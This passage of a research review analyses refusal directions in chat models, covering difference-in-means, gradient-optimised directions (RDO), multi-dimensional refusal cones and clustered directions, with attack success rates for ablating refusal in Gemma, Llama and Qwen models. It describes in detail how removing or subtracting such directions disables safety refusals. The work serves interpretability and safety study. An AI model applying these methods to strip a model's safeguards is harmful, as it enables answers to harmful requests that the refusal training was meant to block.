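They similarly found that, in activations, the leading subspaces for mathematics prompts and for harmful prompts overlapped well beyond chance, in some cases more than the subspaces for two different sets of harmful prompts. They conclude from this that safety is not linearly separable in language models.

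That conclusion is too strong, because harmful and harmless prompts can share much of their variation and still be distinguished by a single direction. Suppose both sets of activations are spread widely, and in the same way, over the first two coordinates, but the third coordinate is 0 for harmless prompts and 1 for harmful ones. The leading two-dimensional subspaces are identical, yet the third coordinate separates the sets perfectly. The ablation results of 2024 are also hard to explain without a single distinguishing direction.

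The weight experiments do matter for interpreting Pan and colleagues' results, though. A large singular value shows that fine-tuning changed a model a lot in some respect, but that respect need not be safety, even though safety was the purpose of the training. To test this, one could fine-tune the same model on an unrelated two-way distinction, such as history versus chemistry questions, and decompose the shift in the same way. If that also gave one dominant direction in the early layers and a peak in effective rank around layer 20, the low rank would be a property of fine-tuning in general.

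An SVD returns orthogonal directions for any matrix, so the directions' orthogonality doesn't show that they are separate mechanisms either. The lay summary of *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* describes a model that uses "several independent factors simultaneously". But if the relevance scores are roughly right, several components at layer 14 contribute to the same direction at layer 25, which would make them inputs to one mechanism.

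## February 2025: refusal directions found by gradient descent

In February 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues published Refusal Direction Optimization (RDO), which keeps the model's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust a vector until adding it makes the model refuse and ablating it makes the model answer. RDO needs no fine-tuned copy for comparison, unlike the method Pan and colleagues published the same month, which could only find directions that fine-tuning had changed. Ablating RDO directions suppresses refusal about as well as ablating DIM directions, but disturbs the rest of the model's behaviour less.

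### Why averages can mislead

A DIM direction is computed from activations alone, so it includes any average difference between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as subject matter or tone, even if the model doesn't use that difference to decide whether to refuse. Testing how the candidate directions affect the model's behaviour afterwards cannot fix a flaw that they all share.

Averages are also less reliable when the activation differences for separate pairs of prompts point in different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) argues that their mean is then probably a poor approximation of the change that would produce the behaviour.

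Wollschläger and colleagues also found that in many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most DIM candidates had side effects too large for them to be usable. In Qwen 2.5 7B, only one combination of layer and token position gave a direction that could induce refusal and had acceptably small side effects when ablated. Gradient descent is not limited to the DIM candidates and can search at any layer.

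### Two properties and three losses

Wollschläger and colleagues require a refusal direction to have two properties. The first is *monotonic scaling*, which means that the probability of refusal should rise steadily as one adds a larger multiple of the direction and fall as one subtracts more. The second is *surgical ablation*, which means that removing the direction should make the model answer harmful prompts it used to refuse without changing its normal behaviour on harmless prompts. These requirements are stricter than the two tests for mediating refusal, which don't measure side effects.

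To search for such a direction, RDO turns the properties into a single number, called a loss, that is lower for better directions. It starts from a random vector and calculates how a small change in each coordinate would affect the loss. It then moves the vector slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. This is gradient descent, the procedure that also trains language models, applied here to one vector instead of billions of weights. The loss is a weighted sum:

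total loss = λ₁ × ablation loss + λ₂ × addition loss + λ₃ × retain loss

The ablation loss measures how poorly the model, with the direction ablated, predicts a target text that begins to answer a harmful prompt. The addition loss measures how poorly the model predicts a target refusal of a harmless prompt when a fixed multiple of the direction is added. Both losses are cross-entropies, so a target token to which the model assigns a probability of 0.5 contributes −ln 0.5 = 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11.

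The retain loss also uses harmless prompts, but with the direction ablated. It compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the ablation, using a measure called KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are the same. If two tokens were equally likely before the ablation and have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 afterwards, the divergence is 0.51.

None of these loss terms directly enforces monotonic scaling, since the addition loss uses only one strength. There is some indirect evidence for the property, because subtracting the direction (adding a negative multiple of it) suppresses refusal even though no loss term trains the direction to do this.

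A toy model with two coordinates shows what each term contributes. It refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2. The second coordinate tracks whether a request touches on a disputed claim. The model uses it to answer carefully but not to decide whether to refuse. The average harmful prompt is at (5, 4) and the average harmless one is at (1, 1), so the DIM vector is (4, 3), or (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1. A harmless question about a popular myth is at (0, 5).

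| Direction | Harmless (1, 1) after adding 5 times the direction | Harmful (5, 4) after ablation | Myth question (0, 5) after ablation | Loss term that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (6, 1): refuses | (0, 4): answers | (0, 5): unchanged | none |
| (−1, 0) | (−4, 1): answers | (0, 4): answers | (0, 5): unchanged | addition |
| (0.6, −0.8) | (4, −3): refuses | (5.12, 3.84): refuses | (2.4, 1.8): refuses | ablation, retain |
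| (0.8, 0.6), DIM | (5, 4): refuses | (−0.12, 0.16): answers | (−2.4, 3.2): altered | retain |

Without the retain loss, the search could return either (1, 0) or the DIM direction, because both pass the tests for mediating refusal. Without the addition loss, it could return (−1, 0), which has the wrong sign. With only the addition loss, it could return (0.6, −0.8). Adding this direction makes the model refuse harmless prompts, but ablating it has little effect because it is almost at right angles to the activation of a typical harmful prompt.

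Wollschläger and colleagues got similar results in Llama 3 8B when they varied the balance between the ablation and addition losses. Over a wide middle range, the directions had ASRs above 80% under both ablation and subtraction. Training with only one of the two losses gave clearly worse results, and with the addition loss alone, the ASR under ablation was 20%.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) explains why addition leaves the direction so undetermined, with an argument that applies to steering vectors of any kind. For small changes, adding a vector v to an activation changes the model's output scores by about Jv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each score is to each coordinate of the activation. If some other vector n has no effect on the output, so that Jn = 0, then J(v + n) = Jv, and no test based on addition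 can distinguish v from v + n. Ablation can distinguish them, because the amount it removes depends on the dot product of the activation with the whole vector, including the part along n.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, but not on refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, adding a random orthogonal vector to the steering vector changed the trait scores by about an eighth of a standard deviation on average, which they treat as negligible. They also report that two sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 had nearly the same effect. This result is suspicious because vectors that point in largely opposite directions should have opposite effects if they steer strongly. The steering may have been too weak to show a difference.

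Wollschläger and colleagues tried a range of weights for the retain loss on Qwen 2.5 3B. Increasing the weight reduced side effects on standard benchmarks and lowered the ASR only slightly, until the weight became too high and the ASR collapsed. Several of the weights gave both a higher ASR and smaller side effects than DIM.

### The comparison with difference-in-means

The main comparison covers seven chat models. Wollschläger and colleagues computed the DIM directions from the same enlarged prompt set they used for RDO, which has 1,184 harmful and 1,184 harmless instructions for training. They trained each RDO direction at the layer the DIM direction came from and gave both directions the same length for addition and subtraction. They also used Arditi and colleagues' selection procedure to pick the final vector from the last steps of training. The table gives ASRs on JailbreakBench in per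 cent and scores on TruthfulQA, the benchmark where ablation had lowered scores most in 2024.

| Model | ASR, ablation: DIM / RDO | ASR, subtraction: DIM / RDO | TruthfulQA, unmodified | TruthfulQA, ablation: DIM / RDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.6 / 79.9 | 71.2 / 69.5 | 55.8 | 47.8 / 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1 / 76.8 | 68.3 / 73.0 | 61.1 | 52.8 / 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.7 / 80.3 | 74.1 / 79.0 | 52.8 | 48.7 / 51.0 |
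| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 53.1 / 53.5 | 55.0 / 65.2 | 46.5 | 42.9 / 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 68.5 / 67.6 | 54.9 / 54.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 / 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.2 / 69.3 | 71.0 / 72.0 | 63.1 | 58.7 / 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.2 / 75.7 | 66.6 / 75.6 | 70.8 | 63.3 / 67.9 |

Under ablation, the two methods perform almost equally. The largest gap is 2.3 points, in favour of DIM, which is well within the noise for a test of 100 prompts. Gradient descent therefore offers little advantage if the only aim is to suppress refusal by ablation.

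The results for subtraction depend on the model and the test set. On JailbreakBench, RDO leads by an average of 4.0 points, mostly because of the smallest and largest Qwen models (1.5B and 14B). The average lead shrinks to 0.2 points on StrongREJECT and 1.2 on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests. On Gemma 2 9B, RDO leads by 4.7 points on JailbreakBench, but DIM leads by 7.3 on StrongREJECT. RDO leads by more than 5 points on all three sets only for the two Qwen models. Wollschläger and colleagues say that their findings carry over to the additional datasets, which is a fair description of the ablation results but somewhat overstates those for subtraction.

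RDO was also slightly better than DIM in most models at inducing refusal of harmless instructions, although both methods worked in all seven.

#### Side effects

The clearest difference is on TruthfulQA, where every model's score fell less with RDO than with DIM. Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 70.8 to 63.3 with DIM (63.4 in another of the paper's tables) but only to 67.9 with RDO. RDO reduced the drop by 40% on average, ranging from 10% for Qwen 2.5 3B to about 61% for Qwen 2.5 14B.

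RDO's retain loss penalises side effects directly, while the DIM procedure only filters out candidates whose side effects are too large. This difference could have given RDO an unfair advantage, but the retain loss used ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, not TruthfulQA questions, so the improvement extended to a kind of prompt not used in the optimisation.

Results on the other benchmarks are less clear. On ARC (science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K, most scores change by around a point or less with either method. RDO usually has the smaller effect, and it avoids the 2.6-point MMLU loss that DIM causes in Llama 3 8B. However, Gemma 2 2B loses 1.2 points on MMLU with RDO and almost nothing with DIM. Llama 3 8B's GSM8K score also changes more with RDO than with DIM, but it improves by 2.7 points. Qwen 2.5 3B does worse with RDO than with DIM on both ARC and GSM8K,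 and the paper's summary of side effects omits that model.

#### Over-refusal

A developer might want to strengthen refusal rather than suppress it, but this also makes the model decline harmless requests. In a later version of the paper, Wollschläger and colleagues tested this trade-off by steering with DIM and RDO directions at a range of strengths and measuring refusal on harmful SORRY-Bench prompts and harmless XSTest prompts. At a given rate of over-refusal, RDO directions led to at least as many refusals of harmful requests as DIM directions, and often more.

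The experiment covered only Gemma 2 2B, though the paper's main text presents this as a general advantage. The result is also slightly odd because no term in the loss discourages over-refusal. The retain loss preserves the model's behavior on harmless prompts only when the direction is ablated, and the addition loss is lower for directions that make the model refuse harmless prompts when added.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) steered three models along eleven averaged directions, most of which had cosine similarities of about 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. Refusal of harmful prompts and over-refusal rose together, with nearly the same trade-off for every direction. They did not test an optimised direction, so the two results are compatible. If both hold up, choosing a different average makes little difference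 to the trade-off, but optimising the direction can improve it in at least one small model.

### What the smaller side effects say about geometry

A different direction can suppress refusal as well as the DIM direction, with less damage. The DIM direction therefore probably mixes refusal with other content that happens to differ between harmful and harmless prompts. In the toy model above, its second coordinate is 0.6 because harmful prompts touch on disputed claims more often than harmless ones. Ablating the DIM direction suppresses refusal but also weakens the model's representation of a disputed claim from 5 to 3.2. Ablating (1, 0) suppresses refusal and leaves that representation at 5.

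Declining to endorse a false premise may be part of refusal, though, so the damage on TruthfulQA, like the drop in 2024, may not come from other content. If it is part of refusal, the retain loss may have steered the optimiser towards a direction that leaves this part intact. DIM would then capture more of the model's refusal behaviour than RDO does. What counts as "other content" depends on which prompts the researchers put in the harmless set.

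The optimised direction also may not isolate refusal. Ablating it still lowered TruthfulQA scores in all seven models, by between 1.8 and 4.4 points. Either the direction retains some unrelated content, or refusal and the careful handling of false claims overlap in a way that no single direction can separate.

The comparison also doesn't show that the directions belong to different mechanisms. In the toy model, the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and only one coordinate controls refusal. To argue for more than one mechanism, Wollschläger and colleagues add conditions to the search, such as requiring that a whole cone of directions mediate refusal, or that ablating one direction leave the expression of another unchanged.

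### Targets that came from the old direction

RDO was meant to avoid the limits of averaging, but it still depends on DIM for the target texts used in its ablation and addition losses. Wollschläger and colleagues ablated the DIM direction to get each model's target answers to harmful requests, and added it to get the target refusals. They did this so that the targets would match each model's own style, and they note that any effective attack could have supplied the targets.

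The optimisation therefore favours a vector that makes the model write what it writes under a DIM intervention. If another direction made the model refuse by asking for clarification instead of saying that the subject is dangerous, a human reader would still count the response as a refusal, but the addition loss would penalise it for not matching the target. This is a realistic concern because Joad and colleagues found that directions for different kinds of refusal differ mainly in how they make the model refuse, from citing a policy to pointing out missing context. A search with one style of target could miss most of that variety.

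The bias is not absolute, because the losses constrain the model's outputs but not its internal activations. Two unrelated mechanisms could in principle produce the same text. As a result, directions that lead to the same words may be separate mechanisms or different ways of operating one mechanism. Their similar effects cannot decide between these explanations, because every direction in the paper, including those in the cones, comes from a search whose targets required those effects.

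Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their discussion of limitations. They say that optimising all the directions on the same targets may keep the directions from capturing fully distinct mechanisms, and that they cannot rule out other undiscovered regions that mediate refusal. Failing to find more directions with this method is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) repeats the search for cones on Qwen3 models with the same three kinds of loss, but uses only the word that typically opens a refusal or an agreement as a target. These targets do not depend on text generated with DIM, but they are still shared, and they may favour directions that do little more than change the first word.

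In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues use no target texts. They choose directions and layers by comparing activations, without looking at the model's output, and report that steering works about as well as with earlier methods. Directions chosen this way cannot be biased by a target's wording, so it would be useful to know how close they are to RDO directions in the same model.

Wollschläger and colleagues suggest training with more diverse targets, or replacing the targets with reinforcement learning, in which a judge model would score the responses. A judge could reward any answer to the request, including one the model would never give with its DIM direction ablated.

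## Cones of refusal directions and how many dimensions they reach

RDO returns one direction per run. To test whether many other directions would work as well, Wollschläger and colleagues extended it to Refusal Cone Optimization (RCO), which searches for regions in which every direction mediates refusal. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. These cones are weaker evidence against a single refusal direction than they seem, because a model with only one such direction would produce much of the same data.

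### What counts as a cone

In symbols, a refusal cone of dimension N is the set of all vectors

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one λᵢ > 0

where b₁ to b_N are the basis vectors and every r has the two refusal properties that RDO looks for. In practice the weights also have an upper limit, because adding too large a vector makes the model's output degenerate.

Wollschläger and colleagues require non-negative weights so that basis vectors cannot counteract each other. This is a sensible precaution, but they do not report how mixtures with negative weights behave, so it remains open whether refusal directions also exist outside the cone.

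The basis must also be orthonormal, meaning that its vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The stated reason is to keep the search from finding the same line several times, but the condition also makes a cone's dimension informative. If ablating r suppresses refusal, then ablating a vector tilted very slightly away from r almost certainly does too, and in a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions there are 5,119 independent ways to tilt it. Any single refusal direction would therefore give a very thin cone of 5,120 dimensions if the basis vectors did not have to be orthogonal. Requiring right angles forces the cone to be wide. In a five-dimensional cone, each edge is 90° from the other edges and 63° from the central direction, (b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ + b₅)/√5.

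However, the right angles come from the method, not the model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the averaged directions for different kinds of refusal were not constrained to be at right angles, and they are typically 53° to 66° apart.

### How RCO searches for one

RCO starts from random basis vectors. At each step it draws random directions from the cone and averages their RDO loss. It then adds the average loss of the basis vectors and adjusts the basis by gradient descent to lower the total. After this adjustment the vectors are usually no longer at right angles to each other, so a standard procedure called Gram–Schmidt corrects them. For example, if a step leaves b₁ = (1, 0, 0) and b₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the procedure subtracts 0.6b₁ from b₂, which gives (0, 0.8, 0), and rescales the result to (0, 1, 0).

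Wollschläger and colleagues sample directions evenly over all unit vectors in the cone. They rejected picking random non-negative weights that add up to 1 and rescaling the resulting vector to length 1, because this favours directions close to the basis vectors. In five dimensions, the samples would be about 56 times as dense at a basis vector as at the centre of the cone.

Even sampling has the opposite drawback of placing few samples near an edge. In five dimensions, only about 2% of samples have a cosine similarity above 0.95 with any basis vector. Yet the edges tend to fail first, because directions in the interior mix several basis vectors, and a strong one can make up for a weak one. Including the basis vectors in the loss made the search more stable and raised the lowest success rates among the samples.

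After training, the researchers searched the last 20 bases for one in which every basis vector mediated refusal. If they found none, they kept the basis whose samples were most effective under ablation. A published cone can therefore include basis vectors that do not mediate refusal, and the paper does not specify which cones were chosen by the second method.

### The cones in seven models

Wollschläger and colleagues tested a cone by drawing 256 directions from it, ablating them one at a time, and measuring the attack success rate (ASR) for each. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* later tested joint ablation of cones found with the same method.

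The paper reports cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models tested. This claim is a little too strong, because the paper's definition of a refusal cone excludes any region containing directions with little effect on refusal, and the directions sampled from a cone varied more in their effect as its dimension grew. In the Qwen 2.5 models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the share of sampled directions with a low attack success rate (ASR) rose with cone dimension, whatever the size of the model. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest samples became markedly worse at five dimensions.

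The paper's main text lists Gemma 2 2B among the models with cones of up to five dimensions. But the appendix suggests that the model does not support a cone that large, so four is the safer figure.

In Qwen 2.5, the smaller models' cones got worse faster with each added dimension. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that larger models appear to support higher-dimensional cones.

They also sampled directions from the Qwen cones and added them to the activations on harmless prompts. Most of these directions induced refusal, even in high-dimensional cones where many directions had failed to suppress it. They infer that inducing refusal is significantly easier than disabling it. For Gemma 2 2B, they also varied the strength of the added direction, using 64 samples from the cone at each strength and 64 harmful prompts. This is the paper's most direct check of monotonic scaling within a cone,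 but it covers only one small model.

### What a single direction would predict

Suppose that refusal depended only on an activation's component along a cone's central direction, c, and that the activation of a typical harmful prompt had no other component within the cone's span. The arithmetic below uses these assumptions, not measurements, to calculate how well the other directions in the cone would work.

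Suppose an activation has a component k along c. This contributes k(s · c) to the activation's component along another unit direction s. Ablating s subtracts that much of s, which lowers the component along c by k(s · c)². The ablation therefore removes a fraction of the component along c equal to the squared cosine similarity between s and c.

For an edge of a five-dimensional cone, the cosine similarity with c is 1/√5, so ablating the edge removes 1/5 of the central component. For a sampled direction with coordinates s₁ to s₅, the share is

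(s · c)² = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅)² / 5

Multiplying out the bracket gives five squares and 20 products of two different coordinates. The squares add up to 1 because s has length 1, and under even sampling each product averages 2/(5π), or about 0.127. The average share is therefore (1 + 20 × 0.127)/5, or about 71%, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

Addition does not involve a square, so adding an edge direction supplies 1/√5, or about 45%, of what adding c at the same length would. The same calculation gives these shares for smaller cones.

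| Cone dimension | Removed by ablating an edge | Removed by ablating a random sample, on average | Supplied by adding an edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% | 71% |
| 3 | 33% | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 25% | 73% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 71% | 45% |

The figures for random samples hardly fall after the second dimension, and would never drop below 64% no matter how many dimensions were added. So for refusal, a typical sample from a five-dimensional cone is still mostly a copy of the central direction.

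Suppose a toy model refuses whenever the five coordinates of its activation add up to more than 10. A typical harmful prompt is at (5, 5, 5, 5, 5), with a sum of 25, and a typical harmless one is at zero. Ablating an average sample from the cone lowers the harmful prompt's sum to about 7.3, and the model answers. Ablating an edge of the cone lowers it only to 20, and the model still refuses. But adding an edge vector as long as the harmful activation raises the harmless prompt's sum to 11.2, and the model refuses.

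This model has exactly one refusal direction, yet it reproduces most of the pattern in the experiments. Most sampled directions suppress refusal, directions at the cone's edges fail first, and inducing refusal still works where suppressing it does not. The 256 samples per cone are therefore weak evidence against a single direction, even when nearly all of them have a high ASR.

Evidence that the edges themselves work would be much more informative. The squared cosine similarities of five orthonormal vectors with any one direction sum to at most 1, so the edges cannot all be close to the direction that controls refusal, wherever in the cone it lies. Ablating at least one of them removes no more than a fifth of the component along that direction. In the toy model, ablating that edge would suppress refusal only if the threshold were above 20, and adding it would induce refusal only if the threshold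 were below 11.2, so no threshold allows both. The same conflict arises in any such model with a cone of three or more dimensions, as long as harmless prompts start at zero and the added vector is no longer than the harmful activation.

A cone of three or more dimensions in which every basis vector passed both tests would therefore be good evidence against this simple account. Wollschläger and colleagues may well have such cones, since they looked for this when they chose the final basis. But they report success rates for samples from the cone, not for the basis vectors. If the samples are spread evenly, only about five of 256 have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with a basis vector. Those five would still remove about 40% of the central component on average, compared with 20% for a basis vector.

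#### Where the arithmetic may fail

In practice, ablation acts at every layer of a nonlinear network, so the effect of a small removal can compound. Suppose later layers rebuild the refusal signal in proportion to what they receive from earlier ones, and ablating an edge removes a fifth of the signal at each stage. Then 51% of the signal (0.8³) remains after three stages and 11% after ten. Ablating an edge could then suppress refusal completely in a model with only one refusal direction. Later layers could also compensate for what an ablation removes, which would make every direction look weaker than it is.

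One could test the single-direction account without relying on these percentages by plotting each sampled direction's ASR against its cosine similarity with the cone's centre. If only the central component mattered, directions equally similar to the centre should have about the same ASR, whichever edge they lean towards. Large differences would show that other components matter too, or that the controlling direction lies off-centre. Comparing the centre with the model's DIM and RDO directions would also help show whether RCO found a new region or built a wide cone around a known direction.

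### Do the directions complement each other?

In another experiment, Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether different directions succeed on different prompts. They sampled several directions from the four-dimensional cone of Gemma 2 2B, ablated each in a separate run, and kept the most effective result for each prompt. In this method, called best-of-N sampling, N is the number of attempts, not the dimension of the cone.

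More attempts give more chances to succeed, so the experiment included a comparison with the same number of attempts. The comparison used the single RDO direction and generated several answers to each prompt with temperature sampling, which picks each token partly at random. The most effective answer to each prompt was again kept.

The cone had the higher attack success rate when only a few attempts were made. According to the paper, this suggests that the cone's directions capture distinct, complementary aspects of refusal, and the success of the attack depends mostly on randomness once there are many attempts.

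Best-of-N gains are larger when the attempts fail on different prompts. If two attempts each succeed on 60% of prompts, keeping the better one for each prompt gives 84% when their failures are independent, but still 60% when they fail on the same prompts. The result therefore suggests that two directions from the cone share fewer failures than two random answers under one direction. The simple account above does not predict this, because under it the central direction should do at least as well as any other on every prompt.

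Ablating different directions can fail on different prompts even if the directions don't act through separate mechanisms. Each ablation also removes some content unrelated to refusal and changes the wording of the answer, so a borderline prompt may get a useful answer under one ablation and not under another. Similarly, an attacker who rephrases a request several times may eventually succeed even if all the phrasings act on the same part of the model.

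Temperature sampling varies the choice of words but not the intervention, so it cannot rule out that any varied set of directions would give the same gain as the cone. Better comparisons would use directions that differ without belonging to a wide cone, such as random small tilts of the RDO direction or the results of several separate RDO runs.

A second result supports the paper's interpretation somewhat better. In best-of-N tests with cones of different dimensions, the ASR increased up to four dimensions and then levelled off. A typical sample would remove less of the central component in a four-dimensional cone (73%) than in a two-dimensional one (82%), which should lower the ASR if only that component mattered. The extra dimensions therefore seem to bring some benefit that offsets this loss, though this benefit could still be variety of the unspecific kind.

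According to the paper's main text, the plateau occurs because Gemma 2 2B probably does not support a larger cone. According to the appendix, RCO probably cannot find a fifth basis vector that preserves the refusal properties, which hints that none exists. The appendix's claim is safer, because a search can fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

### What "dimension five" means

If a single direction, c, controls refusal, the directions that suppress refusal when ablated form a round cone rather than a flat-sided one. This cone contains every direction within a certain angle of c and extends into all the dimensions of the residual stream. RCO then measures how many mutually orthogonal vectors fit inside it. Two fit if ablating a vector must remove half of the component along c to suppress refusal, and five fit if removing a fifth is enough. The dimension RCO measures is therefore higher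 when less of that component has to be removed to stop the model from refusing.

#### The success threshold

The number of dimensions also depends on the ASR a sampled direction must reach to count as a refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues give no such cut-off, and the models start from different levels. A single RDO direction reached an ASR of 53.5% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 75.7% in the 14B model. If each added dimension lowered the ASR by three percentage points in both models, a cut-off of 50% would give the smaller model two dimensions and the larger one nine. The ASR did fall faster in the smaller Qwen models as dimensions were added, so the cut-off cannot fully explain the effect of model size, but it could exaggerate it.

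#### The search

Finding a cone of a given dimension shows that the model has a cone of at least that dimension, provided the untested directions work as well as the tested ones. A failed search shows much less, as a study of truthfulness rather than refusal illustrates. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) adapted RCO in *From Directions to Cones* to simple factual statements, which the model had to judge with "Yes" or "No". They sampled 64 directions from each cone, ablated them on true statements, and counted how often the answer became untruthful. The table gives the average rate in per cent.

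| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |

The larger models hold up better, as they did for refusal. But the figures for Qwen 2.5 3B cannot all reflect what the model supports. A working four-dimensional cone contains many two-dimensional ones, such as the cone with edges (b₁ + b₂)/√2 and (b₃ + b₄)/√2, which avoids the four original edges. If directions in the four-dimensional cone succeed 78.9% of the time, some two-dimensional cone should do about as well, yet the search returned one with a rate of 45.1%, presumably because it did badly on that run.

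The same could have happened with refusal cones. Wollschläger and colleagues trained five candidates for each representationally independent direction, later in their paper, because the results varied so much between runs. They describe no such repeats for the cones. All the cones also share RDO's target texts, so the search may have missed directions that lead to other styles of refusal.

In the truth experiment, a direction that made the model prefer "Yes" to "No" regardless of the statement would pass both tests, because ablation is supposed to turn "Yes" into "No" on true statements and addition to do the reverse on false ones. Yu and colleagues also drew the weights from a uniform distribution before rescaling them. If they drew each weight independently between 0 and 1, their samples cluster near the centre, where the average share removed would be nearer 80% than 71%. In that case,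 high rates in five dimensions are even weaker evidence about the edges than they are for refusal.

They also report that only the first basis vector overlaps with the DIM direction for truth. In Gemma 2 9B, its cosine similarity with DIM is between 0.12 and 0.23, while the values for the other basis vectors are around a billionth. They conclude that DIM captures one part of a richer structure. But random vectors in a space of that size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Values this much smaller almost certainly result from how the procedure built the basis, so they aren't evidence of how the model represents truth.

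Yu and colleagues found no meaningful cone for sentiment or toxicity. For toxicity, the problem arose before the cone search, because they had no working single direction from which to generate target texts. This does not show that toxicity has a zero-dimensional representation, and the absence of a sixth dimension for refusal calls for similar caution.

#### The size of the model

On their project page at the Technical University of Munich, Wollschläger and colleagues write that cone dimension "appears to be related to the size of the model". They suggest that larger models have room for more orthogonal refusal directions because their residual streams are wider, with 5,120 dimensions in Qwen 2.5 14B and 1,536 in the 1.5B model.

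Even a residual stream with 1,536 dimensions has room for 1,536 orthogonal directions, so width cannot directly be the limit. It could matter indirectly, because a narrower residual stream may have to pack its other features more closely together, and a basis vector far from the cone's centre would then soon disturb something the retain loss protects. But models of different sizes differ in more than width, and four sizes from one family are too few to separate the possible causes. A fair comparison would need models of equal width that differ in depth or training.

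A cone's dimension may also depend on how developers trained the model to refuse. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with more varied openings can raise the stable rank of a model's refusal representations. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares, so singular values of 9, 3, 3 and 1 give 100/81, or about 1.2. It measures how far activations spread out, not how many orthogonal directions can suppress refusal, so a higher stable rank need not mean a cone of higher dimension.

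#### Dimensions and mechanisms

In their lay summary, Wollschläger and colleagues write that "multiple, functionally distinct internal mechanisms" drive refusal, but we can't infer their number from the dimension of a cone. For example, the earlier toy model that refused whenever two coordinates summed to more than 6.5 had a two-dimensional cone but only one mechanism.

The first version of the paper, from February 2025, includes a passage that the peer-reviewed version leaves out. In it, Wollschläger and colleagues describe building a cone for Gemma 2 2B with the extra requirement that ablating one basis vector should leave the expression of the others unchanged. This cone's performance fell faster with dimension than an ordinary cone's. They suggested that either the extra requirement makes the search harder or the model has only a few directions that contribute independently to refusal.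 If the second explanation is right, they added, the directions in the ordinary cones depend on each other in non-linear ways. The four usable dimensions in Gemma 2 2B would then correspond to fewer than four independent contributions to refusal.

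## Late 2025: sets of similar directions drawn from clusters of harmful prompts

The edges of a refusal cone are at right angles because Wollschläger and colleagues' search requires it. Late in 2025, two studies dropped this requirement. Both divided harmful prompts into groups and computed a separate DIM direction for each group, which gave similar but not identical directions. The larger study, *SOM Directions are Better than One* by Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), concludes that refusal occupies a curved region of activation space and that removing several similar directions suppresses it much better than removing one. Removing several does seem to work better in at least one model, but the directions are similar largely because of how the method builds them.

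### Different methods give different directions

Winninger's preliminary study (*Research note*, September 2025) compared two ways of finding a refusal direction in Llama 3.2 1B: DIM and a probe, which is a linear classifier trained to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by their activations. The probe's weights form a direction. The two directions were similar in the early layers but diverged later, with cosine similarity falling as low as 0.39. Winninger takes this as evidence against a single refusal direction, because if there were only one, the two methods should give similar directions.

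But the methods can return different directions even if the harmful and harmless sets differ in only one way. Suppose their means differ by (1, 1), and that within each set the second coordinate has three times the standard deviation of the first. DIM returns (1, 1). A good classifier gives less weight to the noisier coordinate and, in the simplest case, divides each difference by the variance, which gives (1, 1/9). The cosine similarity between these directions is 0.78, and additional noisy coordinates can lower it.

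Probes can also differ because they start from different random weights. Each training step changes a probe's weights only by a combination of the training activations. With 1,000 prompts and the 2,048 dimensions of Llama 3.2 1B, training leaves the starting weights unchanged in at least 1,048 dimensions, unless it also penalises large weights. Low similarity between two such probes may therefore come from their starting weights.

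Different directions can act on the same parts of a model. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that steering vectors for refusal work through similar pathways in the network, however researchers obtain them.

### One direction for each topic

Winninger's second idea was to look for several directions on purpose. If a model encodes different kinds of harm differently, averaging over one topic at a time should reveal directions that are lost when averaging over all topics. In the either-or toy model above, harmful prompts like (8, 1, 2) would form their own cluster. Subtracting the harmless mean (2, 0, 2) gives (6, 1, 0), which points mostly toward the first detector.

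Winninger merged five sets of harmful prompts into one set of 1,271 and grouped the prompts by meaning with a separate text-embedding model. A language model named the topic of each group and wrote a harmless counterpart for each prompt. The groups' DIM directions had cosine similarities of around 0.3 with each other.

Removing one, two and then three of these directions from Qwen3-8B made its answers to harmful prompts more compliant each time, but removing only one was not enough to make it comply. Winninger's later paper, *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, reports that the method had an attack success rate (ASR) of 2% with one direction and 37% with five in the same model.

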